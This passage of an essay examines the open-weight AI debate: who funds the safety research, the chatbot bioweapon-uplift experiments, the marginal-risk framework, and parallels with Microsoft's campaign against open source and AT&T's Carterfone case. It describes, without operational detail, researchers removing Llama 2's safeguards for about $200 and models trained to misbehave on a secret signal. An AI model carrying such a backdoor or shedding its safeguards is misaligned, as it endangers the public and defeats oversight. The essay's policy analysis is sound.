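In the most cited experiment, three groups of students without scientific training asked chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four possible pathogens and gave some advice on obtaining them. But no group looked for the same information with a search engine, so the experiment could not show that the chatbots made it easier to find.

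A follow-up study had the same gap. People with some training in biology used two versions of Meta's Llama 2, one with its safeguards removed, to look for ways of obtaining the 1918 influenza virus. They found several of the necessary steps but not all. The researchers had already compiled a complete list of the steps from published sources, without the model.

Other citations led to Anthropic, which had announced that models could soon help attackers but had not published the supporting data. Anthropic declined to comment further on its experiments for Semafor's article *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic*.

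Open Philanthropy had given about $1.4 million to SecureBio, where two of the student experiment's authors worked, and at least $5 million to GovAI. 1a3orn suggested that the funder might sincerely have wanted to know the answer and paid for badly designed experiments, or that it might have wanted research to cite in support of a ban it already favoured. 1a3orn allowed that the truth could lie in between.

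Several researchers answered in the comments. A researcher on the follow-up study accepted that it did not show that current open models significantly increased the risk, because it had no search-engine group, but stood by the warning about future models. Others pointed out that the GovAI paper had not proposed banning existing models, as a footnote made clear. A SecureBio employee said that biosecurity researchers hold some evidence they consider too dangerous to publish. That may well be true, but readers would have to trust people whose funding is in question. 1a3orn replied that anyone who wants a law based on secret evidence has to be above reproach in their reasoning and funding.

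In January 2024, RAND published an experiment that did have a control group. It found no statistically significant difference between how workable biological attack plans were when teams used a chatbot and the internet and when they used the internet alone. RAND had accepted $10 million for biosecurity from Open Philanthropy the previous year, so the funder's grantees could evidently publish reassuring results.

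That result concerned models from 2023 and is weak evidence about today's. Hiebert's *AI Is Reviving Fears Around Bioterrorism. What’s the Real Risk?* describes mixed evidence since then, with some studies finding that chatbots add little to internet searches and others finding rapid yearly gains. GovAI has also continued to work on the question. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) went through double-blind peer review, in which authors and reviewers do not know each other's names. Reviewers can notice flaws such as a missing control group, but they do not choose which questions a funder pays people to study.

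### How a grant can bias advice without an instruction

A grant first affects who works on a question. Open Philanthropy has given more than $580 million to build a field of researchers who study catastrophic risks from AI, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy. Suppose 100 people could do this research, and half of them are worried about open weights. If the funder supports 24 of the worried people and 6 of the others, perhaps because few of the others apply, four in five funded researchers are worried, even though nobody has changed their mind or followed an order.

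Grants also affect what researchers study. A researcher funded to work on biosecurity will ask whether a model could help someone make a virus, and will probably leave others to study how much a small hospital would gain from a free model. Even if each study is accurate, together they can cover the risks of openness far more than its benefits.

Finally, grants affect who is available when lawmakers need advice. Berger wrote in 2024 that without Open Philanthropy's grantees, fewer people with AI experience would have been able to help and policymakers would have acted more slowly. He also told Smith that regulators could later hire the kind of people his organisation funds. Berger describes much the same mechanism as Bordelon's critics, but he considers it a public service. Zwetsloot also defended it, reasonably, on the grounds that Congress has few technical experts of its own and its staff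 may depend on company lobbyists without outside help.

This mechanism favours the funder's beliefs, which need not match a company's interests. Open Philanthropy was paying for AI safety work before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, so it did not adopt the cause to protect an investment. Showing a bias towards Anthropic would require more specific evidence, such as a pattern of refusing money to the company's critics. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that wants to halt frontier development, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund the group in order to serve Anthropic's interests. But a funder might also refuse because it thinks a group's plan is unrealistic, and one refusal is not enough to tell which explanation is right. Coefficient has acknowledged that it holds "a concentrated share" of the funding for AI safety, and has asked other donors to correct its blind spots.

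### Grantees that oppose the companies

Several recipients of this money have opposed leading AI companies on important issues, which should be rare if the money bought support for those companies. Matheny and Alstott of RAND supported licensing in 2023, while Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote that June that he opposed it because it "looks like picking winners". OpenAI's Sam Altman supported licensing, so the proposal did suit one leading company. The Center for AI Safety received over $5 million from Open Philanthropy, and its political arm co-sponsored California's SB 1047, which OpenAI opposed and Anthropic asked legislators to weaken.

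Toner is the clearest counterexample on open weights, having worked for both Open Philanthropy and CSET while opposing permanent limits. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which received millions from Open Philanthropy, wants to stop the development of more powerful AI, which would end Anthropic's business as it now exists. Transformer expects the institute to get little of the new money from Anthropic's staff, so those grants may favour the company more than Moskovitz's have.

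OpenAI has treated some safety groups as opponents. In 2025, while defending itself against Musk's lawsuit, it subpoenaed several non-profits that had criticised its plan to restructure as a more conventional company. That August, a sheriff's deputy delivered one subpoena to the home of Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a small group campaigning for California's SB 53. Calvin said OpenAI had demanded his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI wanted a list of everyone his organisation had talked to about the restructuring.

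OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's position, and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding such groups. That is a fair question to ask of any campaign, and critics of Open Philanthropy ask it too. But OpenAI could have answered it with a list of donors, without anyone's messages to legislators. Calvin said that Musk had no involvement with Encode, that Encode refused to hand over documents, and that OpenAI did not pursue the matter. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

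The Future of Life Institute also received a subpoena. It had taken money from both Musk and the Moskovitz family, so someone looking only at its donors could have suspected it of working for two rival AI companies.

### Who pays for the case for openness

Companies that gain from open models fund non-profits too. Meta and IBM launched the AI Alliance in 2023 to promote open development. Technology companies also pay, through membership fees, for much of the work of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that signed July's letter on open weights. In 2025 Meta commissioned a Linux Foundation study of the economic effects of open-source AI, which concluded that open models lower costs and encourage businesses to adopt AI. That conclusion is plausible, but Meta chose the question, and the study did not estimate misuse.

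The connection is sometimes less direct. Jacobin's *The “Moderate” Think Tank Pushing Dems to Loosen AI Rules* (2026) reports that Simone Coxe, a donor with a stake in Nvidia, sits on the board of the Searchlight Institute, a Washington think tank that urges Democrats towards lighter AI regulation. Nvidia would gain from lighter regulation and more data centres. Jacobin's charge concerns those policies, not open weights in particular, and a board member's investments show no more about Searchlight's reasons than Matheny's seat showed about RAND's.

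EleutherAI, another non-profit signatory, has received money from both sides of the debate. Its early backers included Hugging Face and Stability AI, two companies built around open models, and Open Philanthropy later funded some of its research into how models work internally. EleutherAI continued to publish weights and signed the letter despite Open Philanthropy's funding.

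## Advocates of caution who sell no models

Quite a few people with no model to sell accept the time-window argument, including university researchers and biosecurity specialists, which suggests that it is not only a sales device. But they disagree about what should follow from it, and some of their proposals would burden OpenAI and Anthropic more than any developer of open-weight models. Other people with nothing to sell have examined the same risks and favour openness.

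### What they ask for

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), the policy paper whose citations 1a3orn followed, makes almost exactly the time-window argument. It acknowledges that open-source software has brought large net benefits, and that the models of the day were arguably not yet capable enough to pose the most extreme risks. But it expects some later models to be too risky to publish, "at least initially". Such models might become safe to publish once society was more resilient and safeguards had improved. Until then, developers could release them in stages and give researchers and auditors special access. None of the 22 authors listed an AI developer as an employer, but the paper's main recommendation, delaying publication of the riskiest models, would still help closed developers because free rivals would arrive later.

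AISI asks for less. It agrees that the lag gives defenders time, but it sees the problem as how to balance the benefits of open weights with security. It suggests combining several safeguards in training, auditing and access because none is reliable alone.

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and his colleagues proposed that developers who publish weights should be liable for any catastrophe that someone later causes with them, and should have to insure against it (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023, *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*). Premiums would rise with a model's dangerous abilities. A closed developer would also be liable if someone leaked or stole its weights, but not if a customer caused the catastrophe through its online service. On balance, this proposal also favours closed developers.

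Others want a test that every capable model has to pass. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize. After Anthropic announced Mythos, he told Fortune (2026) that governments should place clearer obligations on developers and there should be "an agency really in charge of overseeing these kinds of decisions". The burden would fall first on closed developers, because they have the most capable models. Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, has long argued that developers should have to show that a system is safe before they release it, whether or not they publish the weights.

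Bengio is less opposed to open weights than this might suggest. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), which he co-wrote, foresees "a balance of proprietary and open-weight model development" if things go well. He also chaired the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which says the benefits of publishing may outweigh the added risk for models not capable enough to be dangerous.

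Some advocates of caution want to stop frontier development altogether. In October 2025 Bengio, Hinton and Russell signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. The ban would end the main project of OpenAI and Anthropic, and it has little to do with whether model weights can be downloaded. Hinton has also been the bluntest of the three about open weights, comparing the release of the biggest models to selling nuclear weapons in an electronics shop.

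### What company staff and outsiders told a survey

In spring 2023, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues invited 92 experts to give their views on 50 things that leading AI companies might do, and 51 replied (*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, 2023). On the item labelled "no unsafe open-sourcing", 84% agreed and 14% disagreed, which made it one of the more disputed items.

Company employees were not the strongest supporters of limits on open weights, as we would expect them to be if profit explained that support. The table shows average agreement with those limits and with three other measures that would mainly burden the companies themselves, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

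| Proposal | AI companies | Universities | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unsafe open-sourcing | 1.24 | 1.36 | 1.27 |
| Pause training of dangerous models | 1.36 | 1.91 | 1.91 |
| Register large training runs in advance | 0.87 | 1.64 | 1.00 |
| Notify a government before release | 0.55 | 1.45 | 1.00 |

The academics were about as willing as company staff to restrict open weights, and seemed more willing to restrict the companies. This evidence is weak, because the survey included only 11 academics and none of the differences on individual items was statistically significant. "AI companies" also included Meta, which was publishing its weights at the time. The researchers chose people for their expertise in AI safety and governance, and such people were probably more worried than most. Few people would say they favoured *unsafe* open-sourcing, so the 84% may hide much disagreement about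 which models are unsafe.

### The experiment on pandemic information

Gopal and colleagues based their insurance proposal on the Llama 2 experiment that 1a3orn criticised. At an event at MIT, seventeen people, ranging from complete non-experts to graduate students in biology, pretended to be terrorists. They spent one to three hours questioning two versions of the model, one with its safeguards and one without. The researchers told participants to state their bad intentions openly. A 2023 model would usually refuse such a blatant request, so it could stand in for a future model with much better safeguards.

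The version with safeguards usually refused, while the other nearly always tried to help. One person obtained almost all the necessary information.

The experiment shows convincingly that people can remove safeguards cheaply. By the researchers' estimate, renting enough computers to train Llama 2 would have cost $3 million to $6 million, while the extra training that removed its safeguards cost about $200. The experiment is much less convincing about how much the model helped participants. It had no comparison group using only a search engine, and participants could search the web while they used the chatbots, so nobody can tell how much of their progress came from the model.

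Gopal and colleagues' answer to this objection was that the model made information faster to find and easier to understand, even if it revealed nothing unavailable elsewhere. They also argued that people are more likely to attempt something that looks feasible. This is plausible, but only a comparison with ordinary search could show how much faster and easier the model made things. They were also extrapolating, because their warning was about future models.

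### The marginal-risk framework

The most careful version of the objection came from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They proposed that anyone who claims open models are dangerous should work through six questions:

1. What is the threat, and who would carry it out?
2. How large is the risk without open models?
3. What defences already exist?
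4. How much risk do open models add?
5. How easily could people defend against the added risk?
6. What does the analysis assume, and how uncertain is it?

The researchers then checked seven studies of misuse against the list. Only one, on computer-generated images of child abuse, addressed all six questions. The MIT experiment fully answered the first and partly answered the third. It offered no evidence that closed models' safeguards would stop a determined attacker. If people can easily get around those safeguards, an open model adds less risk. Kapoor and colleagues pointed out that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong, but it can't establish on its own that publishing weights increases the danger.

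People were already using open models to make fake sexual images of real women and girls, and the researchers judged this added risk considerable and hard to defend against. On biological weapons, they cited RAND's experiment and a similar one from OpenAI, both with reassuring results. OpenAI could have used the opposite result to argue for keeping models closed.

In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the added risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools for finding flaws, and would invest in using them. Supporters of the time-window argument want to secure a similar advantage for defenders, but Kapoor and colleagues thought defenders could get some of those tools from open models, and did not suggest delaying releases to hold attackers back. Their assumption has looked less safe since Mythos, because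 a hospital may have to wait months for tools that a few vetted companies already have.

The framework's authors say that it also offers no way to weigh added risks against added benefits, or to count what people lose when a developer withholds a model. It cannot deal with dangers that nobody has thought of. Still, people on both sides have accepted its central idea. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which Bengio also chaired, described a high-level consensus that marginal risk was the right way to assess openness.

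### Who has to prove what

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil-liberties group, told the Commerce Department in 2024 that open models spread power over technology and culture more widely. CDT (2024) opposed broad regulation based on "speculative risks" and asked for more rigorous research. It conceded that openness does not solve every competition problem and cited Google, which increased its power by publishing a mobile operating system and a browser.

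The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open source, joined the argument over Kimi K3 in July 2026. It argued in *Openness Made All of This Possible* that restrictions would not make Chinese models disappear. It said American researchers would lose the chance to examine them while everyone else went on using them, and startups would have to pay prices set by "the very incumbents advocating for restrictions". It would prefer governments to label and evaluate open models. This is a good argument against banning models that are already public, but it has little bearing on whether a developer should wait six months before publishing a new one.

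The Open Source Initiative also cites research that found no evidence that open-weight models are more vulnerable to misuse than closed ones. That is hard to reconcile with how easily people can remove safeguards once they have the weights. Few people may have done serious harm that way so far, but Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) warn in *Beyond the Binary* against treating the absence of a catastrophe as evidence of safety. These researchers, from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, want developers to publish a capable model's weights only when there is credible evidence that they can control the risks.

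Much of the disagreement is therefore about the burden of proof. Even if everyone agrees that nobody knows whether a new model would help a terrorist, its weights stay private under Özcan and colleagues' rule, while the developer may publish them under CDT's approach. More evidence would bring the two sides closer, but Kapoor and colleagues found in 2024 that such evidence did not exist for most kinds of misuse.

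### How independent they are

The British government funds AISI. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), its roughly 100 employees come from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested, including Claude and Gemini. A body that wanted to protect closed developers would be unlikely to publicise those gaps. But AISI needs closed developers' cooperation to test their models before launch, whereas it can download open-weight models without permission. It also works with Britain's security agencies, which may have their own reasons for wanting powerful models to stay in a few hands.

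Open Philanthropy paid for the MIT experiment and has supported the Centre for the Governance of AI, where many of Seger's co-authors worked. It also gave about $5.5 million to help Russell set up his research centre at Berkeley in 2016. Esvelt published a warning about man-made pandemics in 2022, before most people had heard of chatbots, so he probably didn't adopt the worry to please a funder, though someone who has spent years on one danger may be quick to see it in a new technology. But he and his colleagues also make open-source software, and wrote that they "profoundly regret" their findings.

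Bengio is the scientific director of LawZero, a non-profit he founded to develop safer kinds of AI. In January he told Fortune (2026) that his latest research pointed to a technical solution to AI's biggest risks. The more people fear today's AI, the easier it should be for LawZero to raise money. Its first donors included Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, who had led Anthropic's first large funding round. But restrictions on open weights would also hinder Bengio's own work. He said in a talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, that his group uses the leading open models.

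Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He was also an early investor in Cohere, which sells language models, so he has some commercial interest. Reputation may matter more than money to someone of his standing. A famous scientist who predicts disaster gets invitations and headlines, and may find it hard to back down later. The same applies to LeCun, who has dismissed such fears just as publicly.

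Advocates of openness have similar ties. The marginal-risk paper had 25 authors, most of them at universities, but four came from Meta, GitHub, Hugging Face and Mozilla.ai, all of which build, host or promote open models. Academics also have a stake in openness, because few universities can afford to train a large model and their researchers rely on models that companies give away. Kapoor and colleagues list 11 examples of research that used open models. Technology companies donate to CDT and sponsor the Open Source Initiative, which would also matter less if the most important software were closed.

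A funder's opinions appear to be a poor guide to what a paper will say. A programme at Schmidt Futures, Eric Schmidt's philanthropy, helped fund the marginal-risk paper. A year later, Schmidt co-wrote the nonproliferation proposal that Toner criticised. Toner had given Kapoor and colleagues feedback on their draft of the marginal-risk paper.

### What agreement across stakes can show

There are fewer independent judgements here than names. Five of the seven people who ran the 2023 survey also co-wrote the paper by Seger and colleagues. On the other side, two of CDT's staff co-wrote the marginal-risk paper that CDT cites in its comment. When people base their views on the same inconclusive experiment, their agreement adds no further evidence.

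Even so, the time-window argument seems to convince some people who have no product to protect. Some advocates of withholding weights use open models in their own work, and some also want to halt or heavily regulate the closed developers. Profit from selling closed models cannot explain that combination.

Z.ai, the Chinese developer of GLM-5.2, has also accepted part of the argument, even though it is known for publishing weights and has an interest in open release. In November 2026 it and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published guidelines for releasing such models, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). The framework says that a release is irreversible and that the same dangerous ability is more likely to lead to misuse in an open model than in a closed one. It therefore recommends that developers who plan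 to publish weights respond to warning signs at a lower level of capability than they would for a closed model.

This admission goes against Z.ai's interests, although the company gives up little until it holds back a model because of it. The guidelines may also reassure governments that are considering restrictions, and they lean towards openness in places. Tse and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* as saying that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the risks, but leave out that the sentence was about models too weak to be dangerous.

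None of this shows that the argument is correct. Sincere people can overestimate a danger, and those who wrote about biological weapons in 2023 had little good evidence. People can also agree that open weights carry special risks without agreeing that a longer lag would do more good than harm. AISI has not claimed that it would, and the Open Source Initiative would deny it.

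## When software vendors called open source a security risk

Some advocates of open models have heard warnings like these before. Around the turn of the century Microsoft, which sold closed software, campaigned against open-source software, which anyone could download and change, partly by arguing that it was insecure. The evidence did not support this claim, and Microsoft later embraced open source. Critics who compare today's closed AI developers to Steve Ballmer, Microsoft's chief executive at the time, expect the warnings about open weights to turn out to be wrong too.

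Programmers write software as source code, text that people can read, and then translate it into a binary, the file that a computer runs. Microsoft sold the binary of its Windows operating system and kept the source code secret. The makers of Linux, a rival system, published theirs.

### What Microsoft wrote in private

In August 1998 Vinod Valloppillil, a Microsoft engineer, wrote a confidential memo about open source. Someone leaked it to the programmer Eric Raymond, who published it at Halloween with his own hostile comments. Microsoft's public relations firm confirmed who had written it, Chalmers reported, but the company dismissed it as an engineering study that did not set policy.

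In the memo, now known as Microsoft's *Halloween Document I* (1998), Valloppillil called open source a "direct, short-term revenue and platform threat", but he was more complimentary about its quality. When someone published a way to crash computers over the internet, Linux programmers had a fix ready within 24 hours. Valloppillil thought open source suffered from high management costs, a weak process for planning new features, and customers' doubts about support, but he did not list security as a weakness.

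Valloppillil also suggested a way for Microsoft to fight back against open-source software (OSS). Web servers and email programs communicate through simple shared rules called protocols, so any program that follows them can compete. If Microsoft extended these protocols and added new ones, he wrote, it could "deny OSS projects entry into the market." A second leaked memo included the question of whether the courts could slow Linux down, according to a CNN article quoted in Slashdot's *When Linux Spooked Microsoft*.

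The dispute over open weights has produced little evidence of this kind. In the best-known private document, a 2016 email to OpenAI's other founders, Ilya Sutskever gives safety as a reason for becoming less open. The Halloween memos show that people inside Microsoft had a commercial reason to want security warnings about open source before anyone there gave them in public. But even these memos don't show that the executives who gave the warnings a few years later disbelieved them.

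### Mundie and Ballmer

On May 3, 2001, Craig Mundie, a Microsoft senior vice president, criticised open source in a speech at New York University. In a passage quoted by the Linux news site LWN, he said it had "inherent security risks" but spent more words on other complaints, such as programs splitting into incompatible versions and companies losing control of their intellectual property. According to Directions on Microsoft (2001), a newsletter that follows the company, Microsoft was seeking political support for its business model and trying to raise doubts about Linux. A New York Times article excerpted in Linux Today's *NYTimes* reported that Microsoft acknowledged feeling pressure from free alternatives.

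Four weeks later Ballmer told the Chicago Sun-Times that Linux was "a cancer". He was talking about its licence, as The Register's *Ballmer* explains, though people often quote the remark as a warning of danger. The General Public License (GPL), which covers Linux, requires anyone who distributes a program built from GPL code to publish that program's source. In the same answer he called Linux "good competition" that would force Microsoft to justify its prices. The blog post *Stop quoting Steve Ballmer* complains that most people leave this part out. His remark is therefore a poor precedent for a safety argument, and Microsoft's lobbying of the Pentagon the following year is a better one.

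### Warnings to the government

In May 2002 the Washington Post reported that Microsoft had been pressing the US Defense Department to use less open-source software. One military source described a "barrage" of contacts (Krim 2002, *Open-Source Fight Flares At Pentagon*). Microsoft argued that published code was inherently less secure because criminals could search it for flaws. A company spokesman denied asking for a ban and said Microsoft had not focused on security flaws.

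John Stenbit, the department's chief information officer, told Krim that Microsoft had also complained about the Pentagon paying for research to make free software more secure, which in effect subsidised its competitors. A company worried mainly about the security of military computers would have welcomed that research. The complaint suggests that Microsoft cared more about sales than security, though it may also have sincerely thought open source insecure.

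That June the Alexis de Tocqueville Institution, a Washington think tank, published *Opening the Open Source Debate* by its president, Kenneth Brown. Its announcement, nine months after the September 11 attacks, was headlined *Open Source software may offer target for terrorists*. Brown (2002) argued that secrecy was a program's first line of defence. He warned that attackers with the source code could prepare their tools in advance and then need only a few minutes inside a building to use them. They could also watch the online forums where programmers discuss unfixed flaws, or offer an agency a fix containing a backdoor. Brown asked whether the aviation authorities should use software that thousands of strangers knew intimately to direct 747s.

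Brown's paper also included the best objection to its argument. The software expert David Wheeler told Brown that attackers can already study the binary, so hiding the source is like guarding a building's blueprint while letting people explore the building. Most of the paper was about the GPL, and Bradner (2002), in *Fighting terrorism with obscurity*, complained that its short discussion of security implied that hiding flaws was better than fixing them. Brown was milder than the headline. He told InternetNews that he was recommending further study and did not consider proprietary software better. He also said that his institution had no experts on open source or cryptography.

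His worry about hidden backdoors was realistic. In 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, investigated why logins were taking half a second too long and found a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool included in many versions of Linux. Someone had planted it after spending about two years winning the trust of the volunteer who maintained the tool. Most users had not yet installed the affected version. The project's openness had helped the attacker get in, but it also helped Freund, who was not part of the project, find the backdoor.

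The institution took money from Microsoft. *White Paper Attacks GPL* (Galli, 2002) described it as partly funded by Microsoft, and *'Libertarian' group attacks open source* (Middleton, 2002) reported that it listed the company as a donor. SourceWatch's *AdTI Funding* warns that widespread reports of this funding trace back to a single Wired article that nobody can verify. This warning seems too sceptical, because the institution kept a copy of Middleton's report on its own website. But a Microsoft spokesman said the company had not paid for any specific research, and no public document shows that Microsoft commissioned Brown's paper.

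### What the Defense Department was using

The Pentagon had meanwhile asked MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government, to find out how much open-source software the Defense Department used. Terry Bollinger of MITRE surveyed people by email for two weeks and collected 251 examples of use, involving 115 programs. To judge how much depended on these programs, he considered what would happen if the department banned them all.

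MITRE's *Use of Free and Open-Source Software in the U.S. Department of Defense* (2003) weakened the security argument for a ban. Forty-four of its examples of open-source use came from organisations that worked on security. A ban would have removed OpenBSD, which some networks relied on for protection, and tools for detecting break-ins. It would also have stopped the department from repairing programs itself during an attack, leaving it to wait for a vendor. MITRE expected "immediate, broad, and strongly negative impacts" on the ability of many security groups to defend themselves. Strict enforcement would have temporarily shut down many of the department's websites and internal networks.

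The report is less one-sided about the long run. MITRE thought security would probably recover gradually as vendors fixed the flaws in the replacement products. MITRE expected costs to fall back too, but thought they might later rise again because vendors would no longer face competition from free software. These were informed guesses, and MITRE labelled its chart of them "notional".

Bollinger's survey is good evidence that defenders depended on open-source software, but only weak evidence that such software was safer, because Bollinger did not count flaws in open and closed programs or compare how often attackers broke into them. Nobody had much better evidence at the time. Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told Krim that she had never seen a systematic study showing open source to be more secure. *Is Open Source Trustworthy*, a Purdue University study, asked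 why people believed without real evidence that it was. Stenbit thought the general question academic and wanted to know how secure each program was. In 2003 he told the department to hold open-source software to the same standards as any other software.

MITRE also found that Microsoft's practice did not match its complaints. The GPL applies only to new programs that incorporate GPL code, though Ballmer had said that a company using any open-source software would have to publish the rest of its own. Microsoft was selling a product that included GPL tools, and its Office programs contained open-source compression code. Its licence for a mobile software development kit went further than any other MITRE examined, forbidding customers to use the kit alongside software under several open-source licences. Ira Rubinstein, a Microsoft lawyer, reviewed a draft, so the company had a chance to dispute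 these findings.

### Whether openness helps the attacker

In June 2002 Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge University, argued in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* that both sides were asking the wrong question. Under ideal assumptions, publishing the source code helps attackers and defenders equally. His reasoning goes like this:

1. A large program has many flaws, some much easier to find than others. Testers find the easy ones first, so new ones turn up more and more slowly. After *t* hours of testing, they turn up at a rate of about *K/t*, where *K* is a constant that depends on the program.
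2. Hiding the source makes every flaw harder to find, say λ times harder. In *t* hours the testers now achieve only what they could have done in *t/λ* hours with the source, so they leave more flaws behind. Someone who did have the source would find those at a rate of *λK/t*.
3. The attackers don't have the source either, so they work λ times more slowly than that. Their rate is *K/t*, exactly what it would have been if the program had been open.

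Suppose that after 10,000 hours of testing an open program, an attacker would need another 10,000 hours to find a flaw. If closing the program makes flaws ten times harder to find, the same testing does only as much good as 1,000 hours of testing the open program. An attacker with the source code would then need 1,000 hours to find a flaw. An attacker without it would need ten times as long, or 10,000 hours, the same as for the open program.

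The balance fails if one side gains more from the source than the other. Attackers gain more if they steal a closed program's source while its customers still can't see it, or if the maker of an open program is slow to fix what people report. Anderson thought the debate should focus on these exceptions. He devoted the rest of the paper to companies that use security technology to shut out competitors, which he considered a more pressing problem for open source.

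*Is Open Source Security a Myth?* (Guido Schryen, 2011) compared the published vulnerabilities of 17 widely used open and closed packages, including web browsers, databases and operating systems. It found no significant difference in how often people disclosed new flaws or in how severe they were. How well a vendor fixed them depended on its policy, not on whether the source was public. This fits Anderson's result, although Schryen could count only published flaws, and software will look safer than it is if its vendor fixes flaws quietly. Neither study supports Microsoft's claim that open source was inherently less secure, or the opposite claim that it was inherently safer.

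### How Microsoft changed its mind

Under Satya Nadella, who replaced Ballmer in 2014, Microsoft published the code of .NET, one of its main programming platforms, and joined the Linux Foundation. In 2018 it bought GitHub, the largest site for sharing open-source code, for $7.5 billion. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, admitted in 2020 that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. Sam Altman used the same phrase about OpenAI in 2025. By July 2026 Microsoft was helping to lead the campaign for open-weight models.

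Microsoft's business had changed, because it now rented out computers through its cloud service and many customers wanted to run Linux on them. The supposed danger remained, since anyone could still search the published code for flaws, just as in 2002. This suggests that commercial interest had shaped the earlier warnings, though Microsoft had also had more than a decade to learn that open-source programs could be secure. In 2016, when Ballmer no longer saw Linux as a threat, he said that Microsoft had made a great deal of money by fighting it.

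### The telephone company and the Carterfone

An older case is AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system and for decades forbade customers to attach equipment it had not supplied. The company argued that it was responsible for the whole network and could not protect it, or the people who repaired it, from badly made devices. The rule also protected AT&T's equipment business.

Thomas Carter, a Texas businessman, sold a device that let people on two-way radios talk to people on the telephone. The user placed an ordinary handset in a cradle, so the Carterfone had no electrical connection to the network. AT&T still warned customers not to use it. In 1968 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) found that the Carterfone did no harm and that AT&T's ban was unreasonable. It left AT&T free to propose rules against devices that did cause harm.

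AT&T then required customers to rent a protective connector from the telephone company for each outside device. This rule was narrower but brought AT&T much the same commercial benefit. In 1970, a panel of the National Academy of Sciences agreed with AT&T that uncontrolled connections could damage the network, but concluded that technical standards and certification could prevent this as well as AT&T's connectors could. From 1975, the FCC let manufacturers register equipment that met a published standard.

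### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

When programmers find a flaw in Linux, they publish a repair, and users install it to protect themselves, though it doesn't reach every machine. A criminal running an open-weight model has no reason to install an update that would make it refuse criminal requests, and nobody can take the model back.

Advocates of open source said that many readers would spot a program's flaws. People can run a model's weights, retrain them and study parts of how they work, but they mostly can't read them as a programmer reads source code. If someone has trained a model to misbehave when it receives a secret signal, an outsider may never find out by examining the weights. Open weights still help researchers, but there is less reason than with source code to expect outsiders to find and fix every problem.

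The dispute over Linux was also about flaws in the product. If Brown had been right, the organisations that chose Linux would have suffered most, so the Pentagon could weigh the danger against the benefits and decide for itself. The dispute over AI models is mainly about what users can do to other people. Someone who downloads a model can use it to attack a hospital that has never downloaded one, so customers' choices can't settle this question as they largely settled the one about Linux.

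Writers on AI still confuse the two kinds of risk. R Street Institute's *Mapping the Open-Source AI Debate* illustrates the dangers of open-source AI with a 2024 attack on companies that used Ray, an open-source program for running AI workloads. Ray is ordinary software, and its makers can repair it. The think tank also cites the exposure of DeepSeek's chat histories, which was a failure of the company's online service. The failure would not have affected someone running DeepSeek's weights on a private machine.

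The hacking tool SATAN is a closer parallel to AI models than Linux is. Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema published it in 1995 as a free program that searched networks for weaknesses. Newspapers predicted a wave of break-ins that did not come. By 2002 MITRE's survey included SATAN, and MITRE argued that defenders needed the same tools as attackers. But SATAN looked for weaknesses that experts already knew how to fix, and Farmer and Venema announced the release date in advance, so administrators had some time to prepare. A model like Mythos finds previously unknown flaws, which nobody has fixed yet.

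Anderson's formula shows why that matters. Suppose a new model makes every flaw ten times easier to find, and attackers and defenders get it on the same day. The attacker who needed 10,000 hours to find a flaw in the earlier example now needs 1,000, because the defenders did all their testing without the model. Once the defenders have tested with it for 9,000 hours and installed the repairs, the attacker needs 10,000 hours again. Openness favours neither side in the long run, but the attacker is better off than before until the defenders catch up. If the defenders get the model first, they can test and repair their software before the attacker has it. With 100 copies running at once, they could finish testing in about four days, so they need most of the head start for installing repairs. Defenders can't count on catching up this way against biological weapons, because people can't be patched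 like software.

The history of open source is therefore a poor guide to whether powerful open-weight models are dangerous, but it is better evidence of how companies use safety claims. Microsoft and AT&T both used claims about security or safety against competitors, and those claims did not hold up as stated when people with less at stake examined them. We can't tell from these two cases how often such claims are false, because critics cite them because the claims failed. But the cases do show that a company's expertise is no substitute for an outside check. AT&T knew telephones very well, yet it took the FCC to establish that the Carterfone was harmless.

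## Whether a self-serving motive makes the argument wrong

AT&T profited from warning that outside equipment could damage the telephone network, and independent experts agreed that uncontrolled connections could do so. So a company can have a selfish reason to say something true. Critics of closed developers often show that a company gains from the time-window argument and then treat the argument as refuted. The company's gain matters more when people have to take more of the argument on its word.

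### Arguments and testimony

A listener can examine an argument's premises and conclusion without knowing who made it, but accepts testimony out of trust in the speaker. A company that says open-weight models are months behind and points to published test scores is mostly giving an argument. It is giving testimony if it says that its next model, which no outsider has seen, is far better at hacking.

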